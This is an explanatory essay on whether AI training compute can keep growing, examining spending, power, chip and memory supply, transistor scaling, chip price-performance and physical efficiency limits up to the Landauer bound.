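The assumption about memory bandwidth failed. A 30-fold rise in 20 years is about 19% a year. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips to move more data at once. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the combined bandwidth of all HBM has grown more than fourfold a year, partly from using more chips and partly from putting more memory on each one. Constantin had considered HBM and thought that its price, about $120 a gigabyte against $3 for ordinary memory, and the heat from taller stacks would hold it back,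 but AI companies turned out to be willing to pay for it.

She also assumed that the batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update, would stay the same. Larger batches let more chips work on each update and let a run get through its data in fewer updates. In 2024 Epoch AI allowed for larger batches and estimated that delays inside the hardware would not limit training runs below 3 × 10³⁰ operations, 150,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4.

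Constantin did say that if engineers eased the memory bottleneck by a factor of ten or more, training compute might grow 100- to 1,000-fold by 2030, which is much closer to what happened. She also didn't think the end of scaling would end AI progress. She expected either a slump or an acceleration, depending on how much people improved the models in other ways.

### How much longer spending can grow

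Investment is still rising quickly. The market researcher TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to spend $957 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 106%, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, up another 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. These figures somewhat overstate the growth in computation, because part of the increase comes from more expensive equipment (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026).

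Training costs have risen 3.5× a year, much faster than both of these growth rates, so that trend can continue only if training takes up a growing share of the money. For example, if the largest training run cost 1% of these companies' capital spending, and that spending grew by 60% a year, the largest run would cost as much as all of their capital spending within six years.

The companies are also running out of their own cash. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on savings, loans, new investors or higher revenue. AI revenue has grown very fast in some cases. CNAS reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026. But by the third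 quarter Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on computation, and three more years of fourfold annual growth would take that to about $2.5 trillion.

Bigger projects also take longer. A company can rent chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands within about half a year, but a very large data centre takes up to three years to build and a new chip factory four or five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in computation adds about a year between planning a project and seeing a return. Investors want to see the results of one round of investment before they pay for a much larger one, so longer projects delay the next round. On the earlier trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated that it would arrive around 2035.

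Growth in the world's supply of new AI computing capacity has already slowed, from about 6× a year in 2023 to 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### Power and chip supply

In 2024 Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first physical limit on training, followed by chip production. It judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030 and would need about 6 gigawatts, assuming chips became four times as energy-efficient by then. Without that improvement, the same run would need more than 22 gigawatts. Epoch AI's central estimate was that the best-supplied American company could gather about 8 gigawatts for one run across several sites, with a range of 2 to 45. If chips stopped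 improving, the run could therefore have to wait for new power stations.

For now, chips are scarcer than electricity. CNAS finds that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but chip production overtook it in 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, said in late 2025 that demand was about three times what it could produce. In June 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand still exceeded supply and that TSMC was speeding up its expansion (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). New factories take two to four years to build, and sometimes longer.

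AI companies have obtained many of their chips by outbidding other customers, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the process that joins processors to their memory) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. They could in principle get eight times as many processors by taking the rest from makers of phones and computers, but only once. The memory and packaging for those processors would have to come from new factories.

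After that, supply can grow only as fast as factories expand and chips improve. TSMC's revenue was on course to rise 44% in 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*). If spending on AI chips grew at that rate, the computing capacity sold would grow about 2.1× a year with price-performance improving by 49% a year, and 1.4× without any improvement. Both figures are probably a little high, because some of the extra revenue may come from higher prices.

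The memory market already gives some idea of what a stall would look like. CNAS reports that improvements in memory density have stalled over the past decade, so manufacturers can no longer raise output much without building more factories. The supply of memory for AI has still grown quickly, but that has left less for other buyers. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and analysts expected sales of phones and personal computers to fall by more than a tenth in 2026. The head of the memory maker SK Hynix said the shortage could last until 2030. AI already accounts for more than half of the demand for DRAM, so its share can't double again.

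## What has slowed in chips and what still improves

Progress has slowed in other parts of a computer besides memory. Transistor density now takes almost five years to double, transistors from the newest factories cost more than the ones they replace, and the energy needed for each operation falls more slowly than it once did. But the price-performance of AI chips was still growing by about 50% a year at the end of 2025. Whether this growth can continue depends on its sources, because chip designers can use some of them only once.

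### Transistor counts and density

Koomey (2026) writes in *What's next for computing?* that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". Koomey plotted the average number of transistors on CPUs (the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers) for each year from 1975 to 2025 against a doubling every two years. The counts come from a database of CPUs and GPUs that Koomey's firm built with MIT researchers. MIT opened the database to the public on 17 November (Koomey 2026, *MIT processor database just released*).

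A rougher count suggests a milder slowdown. The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis of Wikipedia's list of microprocessors, finds that transistor counts doubled every 2.12 years between 1970 and 2026. The doubling time was 2.08 years in the older half of the list and 2.44 in the newer half, a difference that could be due to chance. Doubling every 2.44 years, counts rise about 17-fold in a decade, compared with 32-fold at two years.

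The two counts might differ because they cover different chips. Wikipedia's volunteers probably favour remarkable processors, which are often the largest, while Koomey averages over each year's CPUs. Companies can also fit more transistors into their biggest products without shrinking the transistors, by making the chips larger or by joining several pieces of silicon in one package.

Transistor density is a better measure of shrinking. According to Live in the Future's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each*, TSMC could fit about 15 million transistors into a square millimetre in 2011, 171 million in 2020 and 359 million in 2025. That is one doubling every 2.6 years until 2020 and one every 4.7 years since. Real chips fall short of these best-case figures. TSMC advertised that its 2020 process packed logic, the circuits that calculate, 84% more densely than the process before it. But Patel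 and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, put the real gain at about 52%.

The names of chip generations, or nodes, make progress look faster than it is. In TSMC's "5-nanometre" process, Patel and Ahmad report, the closest wires are 28 nanometres apart and the transistors' gates, which switch the current, are 51 nanometres apart. If the names were real lengths, going from 5 to 3 nanometres would increase density 2.8-fold and going from 3 to 2 would increase it 2.25-fold. The first step made logic at most 1.56 times as dense in the version most customers use, and TSMC promised only "more than 1.15 times" for whole chips in the second, according to SemiWiki. The names also aren't comparable between companies. Flamm notes that people in the industry considered TSMC's "10-nanometre" process only half a generation ahead of Intel's 14. The Belgian research centre imec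 now gives more weight to the size of a standard circuit cell, Shilov (2026) reports in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, but its roadmap still names nodes in nanometres, down to 0.3, which is hardly more than the distance between neighbouring silicon atoms.

### Why on-chip memory nearly stopped shrinking

Processors keep the data they need soonest in SRAM, a fast on-chip memory that typically stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell has measured about 0.021 square micrometres since 2020. The first version of its 3-nanometre process made the cell 5% smaller, but too many chips were faulty, and Patel and Ahmad report that TSMC returned to the old size in the second version.

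The memory cell is still the same size at 2 nanometres. Lapedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that TSMC fits 10% more memory into each square millimetre by having more cells share the circuits that read and write them. The cells now fill about 84% of the area, so even removing those circuits entirely would add only about 19% more memory.

SRAM is harder to shrink than logic for two reasons. In recent generations, the current in a transistor ran through upright slivers of silicon called fins, and designers shrank logic cells by using fewer fins. SRAM designers did not have that option, according to TechInsights' *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?*. The second reason is that an SRAM cell holds its bit by balancing transistors against one another. Smaller transistors differ more by chance, and a badly matched cell can lose its bit. A processor contains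 hundreds of millions of these cells and needs nearly all of them to work.

TSMC reportedly plans to shrink its SRAM memory cell by about 19% in 2028, to below 0.017 square micrometres, after eight years of stagnation (凤凰网, *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸*, 2026). If the cell had followed Moore's law for those eight years, it would have shrunk to a sixteenth of its size.

This limits how much a whole chip can shrink. In the typical design that Patel and Ahmad consider, logic takes up 50% of the area, SRAM 30% and analog circuits 20%. If a new process halved the area of the logic and left the rest unchanged, the chip would shrink by only a quarter. Even if the logic took up no space, half the chip would remain.

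### Did transistors stop getting cheaper at 28 nanometres?

Each new generation of chips used to cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops three-dimensional chips, argued in 2014 that this cost had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation, which TSMC introduced in 2011. Or-Bach writes that Google's Milind Shah supported this claim at a 2023 conference with data showing that the cost had stayed flat from one generation to the next.

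Chip buyers' behaviour at the time fits the claim. Flamm reports that Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom complained that their costs at contract manufacturers were no longer falling as they used to. Nvidia and AMD made graphics chips at 28 nanometres for five years and skipped the next generation. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said in 2015 that cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres and would keep rising.

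The evidence against the claim came mainly from Intel, whose figures were inconsistent. In 2012, Intel told investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by about 30% a year in the mid-2000s and by about 18% a year more recently. In 2015, it showed a fall of only 12% to 18% a year for the mid-2000s, speeding up to 19% by 2014. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched to a theoretical measure of density that ignores the space real chips lose to wiring. But many of the graphs supporting the claim were no better. Greg Yeric of ARM Research pointed out in a conference keynote that all the graphs of rising costs came from a single report by the consultancy IBS, which relied on a model (Cadence).

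Later estimates cover more generations. The table gives some of Live in the Future's figures, which assume that every part of a wafer, the silicon disc that factories cut into chips, ends up in a working chip.

| Generation | Year | Wafer price | Transistors per mm² | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $2,000 | 2.5 million | $11.30 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | $3,000 | 15 million | $2.77 |
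| 16 nm | 2014 | $4,600 | 29 million | $2.25 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $10,000 | 91 million | $1.55 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,000 | 171 million | $1.32 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | $20,000 | 292 million | $0.97 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | $30,000 | 359 million | $1.18 |

Live in the Future repeats the 28-nanometre claim, which its own figures contradict. The price of a transistor fell by about 18% a year until 28 nanometres and then by about 9% a year until 3 nanometres. The price rose only at 2 nanometres, by 22%.

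These figures are rough, since TSMC doesn't publish its prices and the densities are best cases. Patel and Ahmad are less optimistic about 3 nanometres. They estimate that a wafer costs about 35% more than at 5 nanometres and holds at most 56% more transistors, so a dollar buys 15% or 16% more of them. In a typical chip with plenty of SRAM, density rises by only about 30%, so a dollar buys slightly fewer transistors than at 5 nanometres. They call even the best case the weakest improvement from any major process in over 50 years, which suggests that the generations since 28 nanometres did bring some improvement.

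Design costs can explain why companies disagreed. By IBS's estimates, which Live in the Future also quotes, designing a chip costs about $51 million at 28 nanometres and $542 million at 5 nanometres. That works out to about $0.50 or $5 per chip if the company makes 100 million chips, and $51 or $542 if it makes one million. A company that sells many chips could therefore save money by moving to smaller transistors, while a smaller company would lose money. Flamm gives a similar explanation for why Intel's costs seemed to fall while its rivals' customers were complaining.

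The cost per transistor therefore probably fell much more slowly after 28 nanometres, but kept falling until about 3. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, the analyst Bajarin (2026) also finds that it was flat or slightly falling until the improved 3-nanometre process and has risen since. Bajarin models manufacturing costs for very large AI chips, which are more likely to contain a defect than smaller ones. He estimates $5.40 per billion transistors at 5 nanometres, four times Live in the Future's figure, and about $11 for A16, the process that follows 2 nanometres. He is more confident about the direction of the trend than the exact numbers.

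The price of a wafer can rise by more than the cost of making it. TSMC kept a record 67.7% of its revenue as gross profit in the second quarter of 2026, so a wafer it sells for $30,000 might cost it about $10,000 to make. Scarcity explains part of the price, and more competition could lower that part. But the factories have also become more expensive. Bajarin estimates that the capacity to process 50,000 wafers a month costs about $16 billion at 5 nanometres and $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nanometres.

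Smaller transistors still improve speed and power use. TSMC promises that 2-nanometre chips run 15% faster than 3-nanometre ones, or use 30% less power at the same speed. If a wafer holds 23% more transistors and each works 15% faster, it does about 41% more computing for 50% more money. The 3-nanometre chips are therefore the better buy for a customer who cares only about the price of silicon, but one who is short of electricity might pay extra for 2-nanometre chips.

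### Why clock speeds stalled

A transistor's clock speed is the number of times per second it can switch, and each switch uses a little energy to charge or discharge the circuit. The power that goes into switching is roughly:

power = transistors switching × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Dennard scaling kept chips from running hotter by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank. If the voltage stays the same, cutting all lengths by 30% doubles the chip's power, because twice as many transistors fit on it, each with 0.7 times the capacitance, and they can switch about 1.4 times as fast (2 × 0.7 × 1.4 is about 2).

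The leakage that Dennard and colleagues had described forced engineers to stop lowering the voltage. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts lets roughly ten times as much current leak through. The 60 millivolts come from the heat energy of electrons, so they don't shrink with the transistor. Cutting a threshold of 0.3 volts by 30% would make the leakage about 32 times as large. Engineers could accept such increases while leakage was tiny, but by the mid-2000s it was wasting a serious share of the power. They had to keep the threshold up, and the supply voltage with it, because a transistor switches slowly when its supply is barely above its threshold.

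Flamm dates the stall in clock speeds to 2003 and 2004. For over a decade afterward, the fastest chip Intel sold ran at 4 gigahertz (4 billion cycles per second). IBM reached 5.5 gigahertz in 2012 with advanced cooling, but its next processors were slower. If speeds had kept rising 40% every two years from 4 gigahertz in 2004, they would have passed 150 gigahertz by 2026.

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. But even at a constant clock speed and voltage, power rises by about 40% with each generation (2 × 0.7). A chip already at its heat limit can run only about 70% of its transistors at full speed after one generation and half of them after two. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. Flamm cites a projection that up to half of a chip's cores might have to stay off by 2018. Designers have since eased the problem by running cores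 more slowly and adding circuits that do one job very efficiently and are off the rest of the time.

More cores help only if a program can divide its work among them, and many ordinary programs can't. This limits AI much less, because most of its arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result can be computed separately. A GPU spreads this work over thousands of small, fairly slow units, so it could improve by adding transistors without making each one faster. That is a large part of why AI hardware kept improving quickly after the end of Dennard scaling slowed improvement in desktop processors.

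Energy efficiency has kept improving since the mid-2000s, but smaller transistors now contribute less to it. Using 30% less power for the same work means doing 43% more work per joule. TSMC took about three years to go from 3 to 2 nanometres, and at a 43% gain every three years, efficiency takes almost six years to double. It used to double about every 18 months, though some of that gain came from better chip design. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, also reports that growth in computation per joule has begun to slow.

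A transistor that switched properly at a much lower voltage would bring back the old gains for a while. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* calls for one that works below 0.3 volts. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 to 0.3 volts would cut that energy more than fivefold. Such a transistor would have to overcome the 60-millivolt rule, which conventional transistors can't do.

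### What a dollar of AI hardware buys

Price-performance, or computing speed per dollar, depends on more than transistors, and for AI chips it has kept growing. Epoch AI calculated it for each quarter from 2023 through 2025 by dividing the combined speed of all units sold of 24 AI chip models by what customers paid for them, in 2025 dollars. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means a doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3).

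The growth came in spurts. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as customers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Price-performance improves little between generations, because chips don't change once they are on sale and their prices fall slowly. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025.

Twelve quarters with one big change of generation are weak evidence of a trend, but a nine-year comparison also shows performance per dollar growing 49% a year. By Epoch AI's figures, the Blackwell-generation GB300 is about 200 times as fast as Nvidia's P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much, so it does about 37 times as much per dollar.

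The trend does not depend on the cheaper chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use. Nvidia's main products alone (the A100, H100, GB200 and GB300, with the H200 counted alongside the H100) went from 0.75 to 2.13 on Epoch AI's scale, about 46% a year. The mix of sellers could still distort the average, because Epoch AI counts what Google and Amazon pay to have their chips made, while Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's profit. On this measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300.

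The precision of the arithmetic matters more. Epoch AI adjusts for the number of bits, but precision still has some effect because the GB300 is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 at 4-bit arithmetic and no faster at 16-bit. If the GB300 is counted only at its 16-bit speed, Nvidia's price-performance grew by about 32% a year from 2023 to 2025. Customers whose software can use 4-bit numbers got the faster growth, but those who need 16 bits got more for their money from the older GB200.

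### Huang's law

In 2018 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, noted that its GPUs were 25 times as fast as five years earlier. That is 90% growth a year, far faster than Moore's law. A journalist later coined "Huang's law" for the claim that GPU performance more than doubles every two years.

Whether Moore's law still holds depends on the measure. The 16-bit speed of AI chips has risen by 36% a year, according to Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. That is a 1.85-fold increase every two years, just short of the doubling the law requires. Epoch AI's figure for growth in price-performance, 49% a year, is a 2.2-fold increase every two years and would satisfy the law.

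Some of Nvidia's examples also include gains from using more chips. Huang pointed out that training AlexNet, an image-recognition network, took six days on two GPUs in 2012 and 18 minutes on Nvidia's DGX-2 in 2018. That is 480 times as fast, but the DGX-2 contains 16 GPUs, so the speedup per GPU was about 60 times, and part of that came from better software.

### From the H100 to the GB200

Comparing two generations of Nvidia chips shows where recent gains came from. The GB200 is a module with more than one GPU, and the figures below are per GPU. The relative price is implied by Epoch AI's estimates.

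| | H100 (2022) | GB200 (2024) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of silicon | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 2.6 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 990 trillion | 2,500 trillion | 2.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, bytes per second | 3.35 trillion | 8 trillion | 2.4 |
| Power | 700 watts | 1,200 watts | 1.7 |
| Price | 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 1 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

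TSMC made both the H100 and the GB200 on versions of its 5-nanometre process, so a new generation of transistors contributed almost nothing to the gain in 16-bit performance. The GB200 has twice as much silicon, in two pieces, each with 30% more transistors than the H100. Each transistor does about as much 16-bit work as before. Nvidia had to use two pieces because a photolithography machine can expose only a little over 800 square millimetres at once, and the H100 already filled nearly all of that area.

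Lower precision adds to this for customers who can use it. The shortest number format is 8 bits on the H100 and 4 bits on the GB200. Moving from 8-bit numbers on the H100 to 4-bit numbers on the GB200 gives five times the speed, and the extra silicon accounts for half of that.

Since the process hardly changed, 2.6 times as many transistors should cost about 2.6 times as much to make. Nvidia charges only 1.44 times as much, so it passed much of this generation's improvement on to its customers. It can do that because production is a small part of the price. Bajarin puts gross margins on GPUs at about 75 per cent, so a chip that sells for $40,000 might cost about $10,000 to make.

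Nvidia's H100 is 3.2 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, but early in 2023 it cost about 2.5 times as much, so buyers got only 27% more performance per dollar. Performance per dollar can therefore stagnate while the technology improves quickly, or jump when the technology has changed little.

### Which gains can be repeated

Lower precision is the clearest example of a gain that runs out, since 4 bits can be halved only twice. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and move faster. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up two terabytes at 16 bits and half a terabyte at 4.

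Another large gain came from units that multiply whole matrices, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. A conventional processor fetches an instruction and two numbers for each multiplication, and the fetching can use more energy than the arithmetic. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. Doing them one at a time would mean fetching 128 numbers, but a matrix unit can load the 32 numbers in the two matrices once and use each of them four times. With 8 × 8 matrices, it uses each number eight times. Larger blocks save more energy, but each increase in size saves less than the one before. If fetching uses 90% of the energy, eliminating it makes the chip ten times as efficient, and any further gain has to come from arithmetic that uses less energy. Designers added these units to GPUs in 2017 and have already achieved most of the gain.

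Package size doesn't face the same limit. Nvidia can join four or eight pieces of silicon in one package, where they exchange data much faster than separate chips could. But each piece costs as much and gives off as much heat as the last, so doubling the package size mostly just doubles the amount of hardware. This makes each "chip" faster but does little to improve price-performance.

Falling margins can raise price-performance a lot, but only up to a limit. If Nvidia's gross margin fell from 75% to 50%, the same chip would sell for half as much. If it fell to zero, which no company could survive for long, the price would halve again. Together, the two cuts would quadruple price-performance, equal to about three and a half years of growth at Epoch AI's rate.

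Higher transistor density is the only gain on this list that engineers have repeated for 60 years, and it is now the slowest. Density now doubles every 4.7 years, which is about 16% a year, and rising wafer prices cancel out the savings per transistor. Moving from 5 to 3 nanometres can still help, since by most estimates the smaller transistors use less power and are no more expensive. After that, price-performance can keep growing at 49% a year only if designers keep finding new techniques to replace those they have exhausted. They have done so until now, but they have no equivalent of Dennard scaling for predicting where the next gain will come from.

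### Peak speed and memory

All of these speeds are peaks. Real programs usually run well below them, mainly because the arithmetic units have to wait for data.

The GB200 can do 2,500 trillion operations per second but read only 8 trillion bytes per second from memory, so it has to do about 310 operations on every byte it reads to run at peak speed. When it runs a language model for one user, it reads the model's parameters from memory to produce each word or piece of a word, and uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit parameter is two bytes long, so the chip does one operation per byte and runs at about 0.3% of its peak speed.

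Serving 310 users at once solves this in principle, because the chip can use each parameter 310 times after reading it once. In practice, the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation, and long conversations take up a lot of memory. Training has less of this problem because it processes many pieces of text together.

For running models, memory bandwidth per dollar can therefore be a better guide than peak speed. It rose by about two-thirds from the H100 to the GB200, almost as much as price-performance. But the GB300 has the same bandwidth as the GB200 and costs about 13% more, so its bandwidth per dollar is lower. It does have more memory, which lets it serve more users at once.

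Designers can add more layers to the stacked memory beside the processor, but each extra layer lowers the chance that the whole stack works. If each layer has a 98% chance of working once it is in the stack, a stack of 12 works 78% of the time and a stack of 16 works 72% of the time. Manufacturers can repair some faults, but Bajarin notes that memory chips that seem sound individually can still produce far fewer working stacks than expected.

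Ordinary memory chips stopped getting much cheaper long before AI companies began to compete for them. In one of the South Korean price indexes that Flamm uses, memory prices fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose slightly over the next five years. Bajarin reports that in the 2026 shortage, buyers have already claimed essentially all the stacked memory that manufacturers can make into 2028.

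Epoch AI's figures end in 2025, so they don't include most of the memory shortage's effect on chip prices. That effect may be smaller than the shortage suggests. Suppose memory makes up a third of what an AI chip costs to produce, and its price doubles. Production then costs a third more, but with a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia could cover this by raising its price by about 8%. Less than three months of growth in price-performance at the recent rate would offset that increase. The shortage is more of a problem for the number of chips that can be made, because AI processors can't work without memory.

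## How long hardware could keep improving

Chip makers plan to keep packing transistors more tightly until about 2041, though much more slowly than Moore's law requires. Physical limits allow far more improvement than those plans would achieve. Chips of the present kind could probably do about 200 times as much computation per joule as they do now, and other kinds of computer perhaps a million times as much or more. How many years progress could continue depends on how fast engineers approach these limits.

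### imec's roadmap

The research centre imec updated its roadmap in May 2026. According to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), it runs from the current 2-nanometre generation to a "0.2-nanometre" one around 2041. The roadmap also gives two physical lengths. The distance between neighbouring gates largely determines a logic cell's width, and engineers measure the cell's height across the surface of the chip, not upwards. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) gives the figures for the years in between. The last column of the table is a rough estimate from multiplying the two lengths.

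| Generation | Year | Distance between gates | Cell height | Cells per unit of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| 1.4 nm | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| 0.5 nm | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| 0.3 nm | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

A 3.2-fold increase in 12 years means one doubling every seven years. Over the same period, Moore's law would require a 64-fold increase, and even TSMC's recent pace of one doubling every 4.7 years would produce a sixfold increase.

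From about 2030 until 2036 the gates stay 42 nanometres apart, so the whole gain in those years has to come from shorter cells. imec's main idea for shortening them is to stack transistors. A logic cell needs both n-type and p-type transistors, which respond to a voltage in opposite ways and today lie side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts one on top of the other. In Intel's experiments, stacking made logic circuits 30% to 50% smaller.

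Stacked transistors are still far from mass production. TSMC has shown a test circuit with about 1,000 transistors, while each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 has 208 billion. IBM presented its own stacked design in June 2026 and said it opened the way to at least another decade of scaling (Chen, *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform*, 2026). In *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*, imec planned to introduce its stacked transistors, called CFETs, with the 0.7-nanometre generation, which the mid-2026 roadmap put at around 2033. By November, imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, expected commercial use only in 2036, three years later, with the 0.5-nanometre generation (快科技, *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年*, 2026).

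Chips that use a cruder kind of stacking are already on sale. Huawei folds a chip's logic circuits into layers instead of stacking individual transistors. 快科技 reports that this raised the density of Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip by 53.5%, to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. But the factory still has to make every layer, so stacking can raise density without making transistors cheaper.

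imec expects even stacked silicon transistors to run into trouble eventually. As a transistor gets shorter, its gate loses control of the current, and imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* proposes replacing the silicon channel with materials a few atoms thick. imec, ASML and TSMC have made such transistors on a standard wafer, and 94% of them worked, according to James (2026), in *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling*. That is impressive for a laboratory and hopeless for a product. If each transistor works 94% of the time, a memory cell with six of them works only 69% of the time.

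Photolithography also has limited room to improve. Today's best production machines have a numerical aperture (the NA in the formula for the smallest feature) of 0.33 and can print features of 13 nanometres. The next machines, at 0.55, can print 8 nanometres. imec may need an aperture of 0.75 for the 0.3-nanometre generation, which by the formula would allow about 6 nanometres. These machines work in a vacuum, where the aperture cannot exceed 1, so better optics could then shrink features by only another quarter. Making them smaller still would require light with a shorter wavelength.

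The roadmap's targets for memory are more ambitious. imec wants to put fast memory into the slab of silicon that connects a processor to its memory chips, and to raise the bandwidth of that memory 200-fold per square millimetre between 2028 and 2041. That is growth of 50% a year, compared with about 10% a year for density. AI chips spend so much time waiting for data that the extra bandwidth could help them more than smaller transistors would. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) are gloomier about the industry as a whole, writing in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in scaling, power and chip cost have "slowed to a crawl" and that huge research efforts now bring small gains.

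### How efficient silicon chips could get

A roadmap shows what engineers hope to build, which may differ from what physics allows. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate the most computation that CMOS chips could ever do per joule. CMOS, which pairs n-type and p-type transistors, is the technology behind nearly all of today's processors.

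Almost all the energy that a chip uses ends up as heat, and Ho and colleagues calculate how much of it comes from switching transistors and how much from charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × capacitance per metre × length × voltage²)

They then estimate how small each quantity could get. For example, a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs at least about 300 transistors, and typically about a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch at once, so the lower end of the range is 30 switches. The upper end is 3,000 because real chips also need control circuits. The middle values in the table are midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

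| Quantity | Range for an ideal chip | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm | 0.63 picofarads per cm |
| Wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.24 volts |

With the middle values, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead draw values at random from the ranges many times, which gives a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. This is lower because high energy use by either the transistors or the wires is enough to pull the result down.

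Nvidia's H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Ho and colleagues' limit is for 4-bit numbers. They divide it by 16 to compare it with the H100, because multiplying numbers four times as long takes about 16 times as much circuitry. The result is 207 times the H100's efficiency. They give even odds that improvement would stop before that point. Their standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the plausible range, one standard deviation either way, runs from about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

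The conversion from 4 to 16 bits matters a good deal, because real chips gain much less from short numbers than the conversion implies. The GB200 is only about four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. Under the same limit, it could improve about 140-fold at 16 bits but about 560-fold at 4 bits.

Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's premise that GPUs are close to the physical optimum. He could answer that physics may permit an improvement that engineers will never find. The limit also leaves out the energy used to read from memory, because Ho and colleagues count only the short wires near the arithmetic circuits. By figures they quote, reading one bit from ordinary memory takes about 5 picojoules, over 30 times as much as a whole 16-bit operation. A chip that did arithmetic 200 times as efficiently would therefore save little energy on a task that consists mostly of fetching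 numbers.

Energy costs also limit how cheap computing can get. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the cost of running it for five years at about $3,000. If chips were free, the same work would still cost about $3,000, so cheaper manufacturing alone could cut the total cost at most elevenfold. Further reductions would require cheaper electricity or chips that use less energy.

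### The Landauer limit

Ho and colleagues' estimate applies to ordinary digital chips. A more general limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer found in 1961, applies to any machine that erases information. It follows from the second law of thermodynamics:

1. Before a bit is erased, it can be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is always 0, so it has half as many possible states.
2. Entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of possible states. Halving that number lowers the entropy by k × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
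3. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the bit loses.
4. At temperature T, that means releasing at least k × T × ln 2 of heat.

At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

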